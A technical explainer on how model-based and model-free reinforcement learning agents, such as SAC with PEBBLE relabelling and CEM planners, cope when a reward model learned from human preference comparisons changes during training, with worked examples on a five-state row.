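# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning when the reward is itself learned

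## What the agent predicts and what it values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number attached to each step of behaviour. In the textbook setting the environment supplies this number, such as a game's score or the distance a simulated robot has walked. For many tasks, nobody can specify such a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which. One remedy is to learn the reward from people. They judge clips of the agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm fits a scoring function, the reward model, to their judgements. The agent then trains on the scores.

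The agent and its reward model usually learn at the same time, so the rewards the agent trains on keep changing. How much trouble this causes depends partly on how the agent stores what it has learned. A model-based agent learns how the world responds to its actions, and can store this separately from the rewards. A model-free agent learns only estimates of how good its actions are, which combine the workings of the world with the rewards.

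### States, actions and values

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s')$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything that happened earlier.

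The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$, which gives a probability to each action in each state. A good policy makes the discounted return large:

$$J_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

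$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[ Q^\pi(s',a') \big] \Big]$$

The value of an action is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If an action gives a reward of 1 and always leads to a state with value 10, its value at discount 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An agent can therefore learn from single steps. After each step, it adds the reward it received to its discounted estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate for the action towards that sum. An agent that knows the action values of the best policy only has to take the action with the largest value.

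The expectation combines $T$ and $R$ into a single number, and we can't tell from that number alone how much is due to the environment's dynamics and how much to the way someone scored them.

In a small example, an agent moves along a row of five states, s1 to s5. In each state it can step left or right, and the step always succeeds. Stepping left from s1 takes the left exit, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. Stepping right from s5 takes the right exit, which gives a reward of 2 and also ends the episode. No other step gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, but the exiting step's own reward is not discounted, so an agent that leaves from s1 receives the full 4. New feedback then changes the reward model so that the left exit gives 1. Any such change to the reward model after new feedback is called a reward update.

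| | Left exit (from s1) | Steps between s1 and s5 | Right exit (from s5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward update | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the reward update | 1 | 0 | 2 |

### What each kind of agent stores

A model-free agent for this row can store just ten numbers, an action value for each of the two actions in each of the five states. It learns these values directly from experience. Some model-free agents also store a policy, or store only a policy.

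A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the row, this model is a list of ten entries such as "s3, left: s2". It doesn't include which outcomes are good. The rewards are in a second list of ten entries, eight of them zero. To choose an action, the agent chains predictions together and adds up the rewards along the way. It can do this before every action, which is called planning at decision time, or it can use the simulated experience to train a policy.

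The reward update makes one entry in the model-based agent's reward list wrong, but all ten dynamics entries are as accurate as before. The model-free agent has no reward list to correct. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that it can't directly repair its values either, because each value is a sum of expected future rewards and the agent doesn't store the parts of that sum, so it can't tell which part to change.

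Definitions of "model-based reinforcement learning" differ in two ways that matter here. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that also store a global solution, meaning a policy or value function for the whole state space. Their definition excludes a system that learns a dynamics model and only ever plans with it. Such a system counts as model-based in the wider sense used below, because it uses a learned dynamics model to choose its actions. Older texts also include the reward in the model. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines the model as the transition probabilities and the reward function together. Moerland and colleagues agree that the reward technically belongs there, but they concentrate on the dynamics because the reward is usually easier to learn, being one extra number to predict. That is reasonable when every recorded step includes its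 reward. When the reward has to come from people, the records don't include it, and it can become harder to learn than the dynamics.

The two kinds of agent are also less distinct than their names suggest. Many model-free agents, including soft actor-critic, train from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. Moerland and colleagues point out that such a buffer can be seen as a transition model that keeps the raw data instead of a summary. So a model-free agent may well hold information about the dynamics that does not change when the reward is updated, even though its action values combine the dynamics with the reward.

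### Devaluation experiments

Psychologists studied what animals store when they learn long before engineers asked the same question about programs. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn something like a map, including which action brings about which outcome. The two accounts lead to different predictions about what a rat will do if it has learned to press a lever for food and then stops wanting the food.

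*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first test of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Both groups could then press the lever again, but no pellets came, so the rats could learn nothing new about what pressing led to. The rats with the aversion pressed less. They had learned on separate occasions that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are now bad, and they combined the two.

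According to Drummond and Niv, rats with moderate training (about four daily sessions) press less for a reward after it is devalued, while rats with extensive training (about fifteen) keep pressing. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the persistent behaviour habitual. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, mapped this pair onto reinforcement learning. In their account, habits use cached values, as a model-free agent does, and goal-directed action searches through predicted consequences, as a model-based agent does. They also explained why a brain might benefit from both. Cached values take little computation to use but are slow to learn and correct. Search makes better use of limited experience, but it takes more computation and its errors build up with every step it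 looks ahead. Their model therefore uses whichever system's estimate is more certain.

Balleine and colleagues found a result that fits this, although they tested only sixteen rats. To get sucrose, the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain (in the opposite order for half of them). After the sucrose was paired once with illness, they did less of the second action, the one just before the reward, but just as much of the first.

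The evidence for habits of this kind is much weaker in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students to press keys for money, for one day or for three, and then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Extra training did not make responding any more habitual, and about two thirds of the participants clearly adjusted. Those who kept pressing tended to still rate the devalued reward as attractive, so they may have been pursuing something they wanted. Three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) also found no habits after three days of overtraining, using a test that changes whether the action produces the reward. These results don't affect the computational distinction, which holds by construction in a program, but they do suggest a check for programs.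 If an agent keeps heading for the left exit, it is worth checking whether the feedback changed the reward model, because stale action values are only one possible explanation.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

The rats' new reward came from their own bodies, but an artificial agent has to get its reward from people. The most common method is preference comparison, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. This is easier than giving consistent numerical scores, and *PrefO2O* (2026) notes that, unlike a demonstration, it doesn't require precise guidance on individual actions.

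The system built by Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts and trains on scores from the current reward model. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. Its original form, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and taking the score of a clip $\sigma$ to be the sum of its predicted rewards $\hat r$, gives

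$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal sums give a 50% chance that the person prefers either clip, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

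where $\mu$ records the answer: all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a 73% chance. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the other, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment pushes the scores the other way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human raters slip up even when the difference is obvious.

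Under this formula, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes both sums equally when the clips have equal length, so no comparison can reveal the constant. But the agent's best behaviour can depend on it. If 1 is added to every step in the five-state row, the agent does best never to leave, because 1 per step for ever is worth 10 at discount 0.9, while walking out of the left exit from s1 is worth only 5. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. They had already removed episodes of varying length for a different reason: the moment an episode ends can leak information about the task.

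The method requires little human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match the performance of training on the true reward, and each comparison took a person three to five seconds.

### Why the reward model keeps changing

Collecting all the comparisons at the start would give the agent a fixed target, but this did poorly when Christiano and colleagues tried it. The early clips show an untrained agent, so the reward model learns to score the situations such an agent gets into and must extrapolate to others. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour correct such errors, but each batch changes the reward. Christiano and colleagues collected most of the labels early and fewer as training went on, but continued collecting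 them throughout.

Later systems follow the same cycle. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) give the teacher a new batch of comparisons at regular intervals, refit the reward model, and recompute the rewards for all stored experience before training continues. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes the same routine with a language model in place of the human judge.

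### Predictive facts and normative reward

The dynamics model and the reward model are both learned functions, and both can be wrong, but their errors are found in different ways. If the dynamics model predicts s2 and the agent lands in s4, the agent can detect the error at the next time step without human help. Every step it takes tests the dynamics model in this way. But the agent cannot learn by walking up and down the row that the left exit ought to count for 1 instead of 4. That is a normative matter, which it can learn only from people. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

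Most benchmarks don't show this difference because they replace the person with a script that compares clips by a known reward. That reward is only someone's attempt to write down what they wanted. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on its standard hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Another agent walked on both legs after 200 comparisons from a human trainer.

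The distinction between prediction and value is less clear inside a trained reward model. In the driving game Enduro, human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which is partly a prediction that passing will follow. The resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score. Researchers also dispute what people's comparisons express. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) argues that the summed-reward formula is flawed and that a model based on regret is an improvement. Regret is roughly how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. If people do judge clips that way, their answers depend on what the agent could have done instead, which is a fact about the environment's dynamics.

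## How soft actor-critic absorbs a change of reward

Many agents that learn from preference comparisons are built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, designed it to train repeatedly on old experience, because methods that need fresh data for every update require a great deal of it on hard tasks. This reuse causes trouble when the reward is itself learned, since the old experience is stored with rewards from earlier versions of the reward model.

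### Where the reward enters

SAC trains a critic, which is a neural network $Q_\theta$ that estimates action values, and an actor, which is a network $\pi_\phi$ that serves as the policy. The subscripts $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the networks' adjustable weights. After each step the agent stores a record in the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Training draws random batches of these records and adjusts the critic to reduce

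$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - (r_t + \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1}))\big)^2\Big]$$

$$V_{\bar\theta}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The critic's target is $r_t + \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1})$, which has the same form as the Bellman equation. The next state's value comes from the target network $Q_{\bar\theta}$, a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps training stable. The term $-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ is a bonus for randomness. It is large when the policy picks an unlikely action, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets its weight relative to reward.

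The actor trains on the same batches, to reduce

$$J_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s_t) - Q_\theta(s_t,a)\big]$$

The actor update moves probability towards actions with high critic values, while the temperature term keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. With a handful of discrete actions, the best actor for a given critic would choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the critic's value for that action and $\alpha$ is the temperature.

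The reward $r_t$ appears only in the critic's loss, so the actor learns about the reward only through the critic. Just after a reward update, the rewards stored in the buffer, the critic trained on them, and the actor trained on the critic are all out of date, and they have to be updated in that order.

After the update, the temperature may also no longer suit the scale of the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In SAC, it halves the relative weight of the randomness bonus, so the best policy becomes less random. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust the temperature during training so that the policy's average randomness matches a set target. This works when the reward model's scale drifts, but the adjustment also takes some training steps.

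### The five-state row after a reward update

In the five-state row, the left exit gives 4 before the update and 1 after it, the right exit gives 2 throughout, and the discount is 0.9. Before the update, an agent in s1 gets 4 immediately by exiting left. The left exit is one step further from s2, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 there. Even from s5 it is worth 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62, more than the 2 from the right exit. After the update, the right exit is better from every state, even s1, where it is worth 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 against 1 for exiting left. The Bellman equation, with the best action taken in every later state, gives the values in the table.

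| State | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 4 | 3.24 | 1 | 1.31 |
| s2 | 3.60 | 2.92 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| s3 | 3.24 | 2.62 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| s4 | 2.92 | 2.36 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| s5 | 2.62 | 2 | 1.62 | 2 |

The change to one reward altered nine of the ten optimal action values, all except the value of stepping right from s5. The best action in all five states switched from left to right.

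The agent has to compute the new table. To see how long this takes under good conditions, suppose it already has the right rewards and knows exactly where every step leads. It starts from the old state values (the value of the best action in each state) and recomputes all five at once, each from its neighbours' values in the previous round. One such round is called a synchronous sweep.

| Sweep | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
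|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 2.13 | 1.91 | 2.13 | 1.91 | 2.13 |
| 7 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.72 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
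| 10 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

It takes eleven sweeps. In the first, s1 can get 1 from the left exit or 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 from stepping right to s2, so its value becomes 3.24. But the 3.6 at s2 was the value of stepping left to s1 and collecting a reward of 4, which no longer exists. In the second sweep, s2 gets 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 from s1. Because each state's outdated value is computed from the other's, only the discount shrinks them. After $k$ sweeps the largest leftover of the old reward is $4 \times 0.9^k$. At s1 it has to fall below the true value of 1.31, and it is 1.39 after ten sweeps and 1.26 after eleven.

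Starting from zero takes only five sweeps, because no value starts too high. The first sweep sets s5 to 2, the second sets s4 to 1.8, and the right exit's value then moves one state further left each time until it reaches s1. Old values adjust slowly when a reward is lost. If the left exit rose from 1 to 4 instead, they would reach the new values in five sweeps, because each state takes on a higher value as soon as a neighbour has one. If the left exit dropped only from 4 to 3.8, the old values would also need five sweeps, and the best action would never change. The delay is worst when a large reward turns out to be a mistake and the discount is close to 1. At a discount of 0.99, which is common in practice, the drop from 4 to 1 takes 73 sweeps from the old values and still only five from zero.

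Until the state values are updated, an agent that combined them with the corrected rewards would walk back and forth between s1 and s2 without leaving. It would step left from s2 because s1 still has a value of 4, and right from s1 because s2 still has a value of 3.6.

Unlike exact sweeps, SAC moves a network towards targets computed on random batches, and it averages over the actor's choices instead of taking the best action. Both differences make the correction less regular, and the target network slows it down. In Lee and colleagues' settings for PEBBLE, their preference-based agent, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second critic update, so it would need about 138 such moves to close half the gap even if the critic stopped changing. To guard against values that are too high, Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and use the smaller of their estimates,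 but this helps little here because both critics learned from the same outdated rewards.

The actor is the last part to adjust. At a temperature of 0.1, an actor fully fitted to the old values in s3 (3.24 for left and 2.62 for right) steps left 99.8% of the time. The actor also collects the new data, so for a while the buffer keeps filling with trips to the left exit.

### Keeping old rewards out of training

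The sweeps assumed that the agent had the right rewards. A plain SAC agent doesn't, because its buffer keeps the scores the reward model gave at the time. The record "s1, left, exit" may appear hundreds of times with a reward of 4 and a few times with a reward of 1. The critic minimises a squared error, so it learns the average. If a fraction $f$ of these records carries the old reward of 4, the critic learns a value of $1 + 3f$ for the left exit. In s3, halfway along the row, the agent prefers the left exit until $f$ falls below one third. In s1 it does so until $f$ falls below about 10%, which might take a very long time.

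Christiano and colleagues avoided this by not keeping a buffer. Because they expected the learned reward to change during training, they chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and cope better with such changes. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for simulated robots. Both methods are on-policy, which means that they train only on data from the current policy and then discard it, so they don't reuse old rewards. The networks still have to unlearn what they learned from earlier rewards. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues tuned TRPO's bonus for randomness, since TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy and can therefore explore too little when the reward changes. The larger drawback is that on-policy methods need more data, because the agent has to act in the environment again for nearly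 every update.

Lee and colleagues kept the buffer and corrected it. Their algorithm PEBBLE (2021) runs as follows.

1. The agent explores for a while without any task reward, which gives the teacher more varied clips to judge.
2. At fixed intervals, the system picks pairs of clips and the teacher compares them. By default it draws a large batch of pairs and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50.
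3. The system refits the reward model, an average of three small networks, to all comparisons so far. A squashing function keeps each network's output between −1 and 1, which also limits how far the scale of the reward can drift.
4. The system recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer with the new reward model. This is relabelling.
5. SAC continues training on the relabelled buffer and adds new transitions, scored by the current reward model, until the next round of comparisons.

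Stored transitions can be relabelled because only their rewards depend on the reward model. The agent stepped left in s1 and exited the row, and that stays true under any reward. The stored reward of 4 was the old reward model's estimate, and the system can replace it by running the new model on the stored state and action. This takes no new steps in the environment and no human time. The transitions can come from an earlier policy because SAC is off-policy, meaning its critic can learn from any policy's actions.

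The feedback schedules in PEBBLE's experiments show how often the target moves. The last column is the budget divided by the number of comparisons per round.

| Simulated tasks | Largest budget of comparisons | Steps between rounds | Comparisons per round | Reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, Cheetah-run | 1,400 | 20,000 | 140 | 10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,400 | 20,000 | 70 | 20 |
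| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10,000 | 2,400 | 64 | about 156 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 50,000 | 4,800 | 128 | about 390 |

A scripted teacher judged the comparisons in these runs. On the three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. A PPO agent based on the method of Christiano and colleagues got up to 2,100 comparisons and still performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. On the six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE also matched SAC trained on the true reward, but with the much larger numbers of comparisons shown in the table.

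Lee and colleagues tested relabelling separately on Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per variant. An agent with relabelling did far better than one that left the old rewards in the buffer, and exploratory pre-training improved performance further. The test covered only one task and about 20 reward updates, so it doesn't show how the benefit grows when the reward changes hundreds of times. Relabelling should probably matter more then, since without it each update leaves another set of contradictory scores in the buffer.

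Relabelling corrects only the stored rewards. The critic and the actor start from their old weights and must adapt to the new reward through training, which takes the eleven sweeps above even when the relabelling is perfect.

### The buffer as a dynamics model

If a replay buffer is already a kind of transition model, and relabelling keeps its rewards up to date, it isn't obvious what a learned dynamics model would add.

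Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argued that a learned model often adds nothing over replaying stored data. Many model-based agents take a stored state, predict the next state with a learned model, and train the critic on this imagined step. If the model were perfect on everything the agent had seen, the imagined steps would be identical to the stored ones, and the agent could have replayed the buffer with less computation. A real model is imperfect, so its imagined steps from those same states should, if anything, be worse.

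They also showed that the imagined version can fail in a way that plain replay can't. When value estimates are linear in the state's features, learning a policy's values from uniformly replayed episodes is stable. But if the agent starts from stored states and uses a learned model to generate the next ones, the estimates can grow without limit. The model can produce states that the buffer rarely or never contains. Training never corrects the values of those states directly, but they still shift whenever the weights change, so their errors can keep growing.

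Van Hasselt and colleagues ran their test on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a model-based agent also published in 2019, used 102,400 interactions per game to train a network that predicted the screen, and trained its policy on 15.2 million steps imagined with that network. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave a replay-based agent, Rainbow DQN, a similar amount of real data and 3.2 million replayed steps. They changed little else, apart from having it look 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when computing its targets and begin replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after about 70,000 interactions, finished roughly 25% higher, and won on 17 of the 26 games. The comparison covers only one model-based agent, so it shows that replay was a strong competitor, but not that it always wins. The games also had fixed rewards, so neither agent had to adapt to a change of reward.

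The argument has limits, and van Hasselt and colleagues name several of them. It holds only for states and actions the agent has recorded, because a buffer has no data on what would follow an untried action. A buffer also can't be used to plan from the agent's current state. In a rich environment that exact state is unlikely to be in the buffer, and if it is, the buffer holds only the one continuation that happened. In a small maze of four rooms, an agent that searched forward from its current state with a learned model needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes, and searching deeper reduced the number further. Model errors also do less harm in forward search. If the model predicts a shortcut that isn't there, the agent walks towards it and records data that correct the mistake, and the critic never trains on the imagined shortcut. Memory is a more practical limit, because a buffer must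 either grow with every step or discard old ones.

A reward update makes the first of these limits more serious. The old reward shaped where the agent went, so the buffer has the most data from places that reward favoured. In the row, an agent that has been walking left for thousands of steps may have few or no records of leaving from s5. If there are none, relabelling cannot supply the value of 2, and the critic's best option is the left exit at 1. A dynamics model trained on the same steps has the same gap in its data. It may fill the gap by generalising, for instance from steps right that always moved the agent one state to the right, but it may generalise wrongly at the end of the row. PEBBLE's initial exploration phase reduces this problem by filling part of the buffer before any reward has narrowed the agent's path.

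### What agents built on SAC achieve now

SAC with a fully relabelled buffer is still in use. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from foundation models, uses PEBBLE as the base for every method it compares. It relabels the whole buffer whenever it fits a new reward model, with up to 20,000 labels in all. The main changes since 2021 have been to the reward model and the supply of labels.

PEBBLE needs a large budget of comparisons to match SAC. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) measured PEBBLE's return as a fraction of the return of SAC with the true reward, averaged over all of training, so slow learning lowers the score. With 500 comparisons, PEBBLE reached 0.74 on Walker-walk, 0.86 on Cheetah-run and 0.56 on Quadruped-walk. With 50, it reached 0.21, 0.35 and 0.38. On Sweep Into it reached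 only 0.28 with 10,000 comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues then trained part of the reward model to also predict the next state, which lets it learn from every transition in the buffer and not just from the clips the teacher compared. One version raised the average over five tasks and two budgets from 0.46 to 0.64, but another failed completely on the robot-arm tasks.

Other work has tried to reduce the need for human labels. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human comparisons with those of a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. On five robot-arm tasks, its SAC agent matched or exceeded PEBBLE with half as many annotations.

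Wrong labels do more damage than too few labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEBBLE's final return on the robot-arm task Hammer was about 2,478 when a random 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 468 when 40% were. On Sweep Into, it fell from about 850 to 37, although the runs at 10% varied so widely that the 850 figure is very uncertain. Relabelling contributes to this damage because it applies the reward model's errors to every stored transition at once.

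Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated four raters, one of whom consistently tended to prefer the worse clip. PEBBLE's success rate on Sweep Into then stayed near zero. Their method learns a trust value for each rater and multiplies it by the difference between the two clips' summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who answers at random gets a value near zero and loses influence, while a consistently contrary rater gets a negative value, which reverses the effect of their answers. With this change, the same SAC agent reached about 85% success on Sweep Into, against 100% for SAC with the true reward, and on Cheetah-run it ended up tracking SAC with the true reward. The method needs the reliable raters to outnumber the contrary ones. In synthetic tests without an agent, it learned the reversed reward every time when three of four raters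 were contrary.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct recent comparison with a model-based agent. It tests agents on ten robot-arm tasks for a million steps each, with a scripted teacher, and averages success over all of training. Of two successors of PEBBLE, RUNE, which adds a bonus for visiting states where the reward model is uncertain, averaged 60.8%, and MRN, which tunes the reward model by how well the critic does, averaged 61.6%. Their scores varied widely by task. For example, RUNE scored 91.5% on closing a door but 4.6% on hammering. A model-based agent that planned with a learned dynamics model, but without special exploration, averaged 62.6%.

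So in these tasks, a learned dynamics model by itself helped about as much as a relabelled buffer with a better reward model or an exploration bonus. It did much better on unlocking a door (85% against 56% and 66%) and much worse on Sweep Into (1% against 36% and 28%). The comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of separating dynamics from reward, because the planning agent looked only a limited number of steps ahead and used a learned action value beyond that. The action value had to be relearned after every reward update, as in SAC.

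## Planning again with the same dynamics model

The planning agent that Nabail and colleagues tested still had to relearn an action value after every reward update. A planner that simulates far enough doesn't need an action value. It can keep its dynamics model, replace its reward model with the new one, and search again.

### Learning to predict the next state

A dynamics model can train on the transitions in a replay buffer with the rewards left out. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, built an agent named MoP-RL that learns its reward from preference comparisons and chooses its actions by planning. Its dynamics model is a neural network $\hat f_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, and training minimises

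$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}(\phi) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \big(s' - \hat f_\phi(s,a)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the predicted next state, and the second keeps the weights small. The network predicts the change in state and adds it to the current state. The loss doesn't include human judgements, so updating the reward doesn't make the trained model less accurate.

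The dynamics model depends on which states the agent has visited. For a simple maze, Liu and colleagues collected transitions by taking random actions. Random actions explore too little in harder tasks, so for those they trained a SAC agent whose only reward was a novelty bonus, which is high in rarely visited states.

A single network's prediction doesn't show how reliable it is. Many systems therefore train an ensemble of several networks that start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. Their predictions converge where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the variance between five such networks to measure what the agent doesn't yet know. This works better than prediction error when the environment is partly random. The error in predicting a coin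 flip never goes away, but with enough data all five networks predict the same average, so the variance between them disappears.

If the agent observes the world through a camera, predicting every pixel of the next image takes a lot of computation, and most pixels are irrelevant to the task. An encoder network can instead compress each image into a set of numbers, called the latent state, and the dynamics model then predicts the next latent state. If the two networks are trained together only to minimize prediction error, the encoder can reduce that error to zero by giving every image the same latent state, a failure known as collapse.

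There are several ways to prevent collapse. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and trains only the dynamics model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains both networks together and adds one term to the loss, which pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution that a constant output can't match. The model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Some older agents avoid collapse by also training the latent state to predict the reward, but this mixes the reward into the dynamics model.

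### Searching for a plan

In the five-state row there are only 32 sequences of five steps, and a program can try them all. A robot arm's action consists of several continuous numbers, so nobody can list the possibilities. Most of the planners described here use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which searches by repeated sampling:

1. Draw many action sequences of a fixed length $H$ from a probability distribution, which is broad at first.
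2. Simulate each sequence with the dynamics model, starting from the current state.
3. Score each sequence with the current reward model.
4. Keep the best few, known as the elites.
5. Fit the distribution to the elites and return to step 1, for a set number of rounds.
6. Execute the first action of the final average sequence, observe the real next state, and plan again from there.

Leaving out a novelty bonus that MoP-RL adds during exploration, the score in step 3 is

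$$\tilde R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat r_\theta(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f_\phi(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the reward model. A reward update changes $\hat r_\theta$ and leaves the other five steps as they were. The new reward therefore takes effect at the next action.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) gives typical settings of 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds, or 9,000 simulated sequences per plan. We can follow the search in the row with the same 300 sequences and 30 elites. Suppose the agent is in s1 after the reward update, so the left exit gives 1 and the right exit gives 2, and the search starts with left and right equally likely at each of five steps. On average, about 9 of the 300 sequences go right at every step and score 1.31 after discounting, while about 150 go left at the first step and score 1. The 30 elites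 are therefore the 9 sequences that reach the right exit and 21 that leave by the left exit.

Fitting to these elites lowers the probability of stepping right first to 0.31. It raises the probability of stepping right at each later step to 0.66, because steps taken after a sequence leaves the row earn no reward and stay random. About 17 sequences reach the right exit in the second round and about 93 in the third, so all 30 of the third round's elites reach it. With only ten sequences per round, there is a 73% chance that none reaches the right exit in the first round, and the search would probably settle on the left exit. So a planner with the right reward and a perfect dynamics model can still choose badly if it searches too little.

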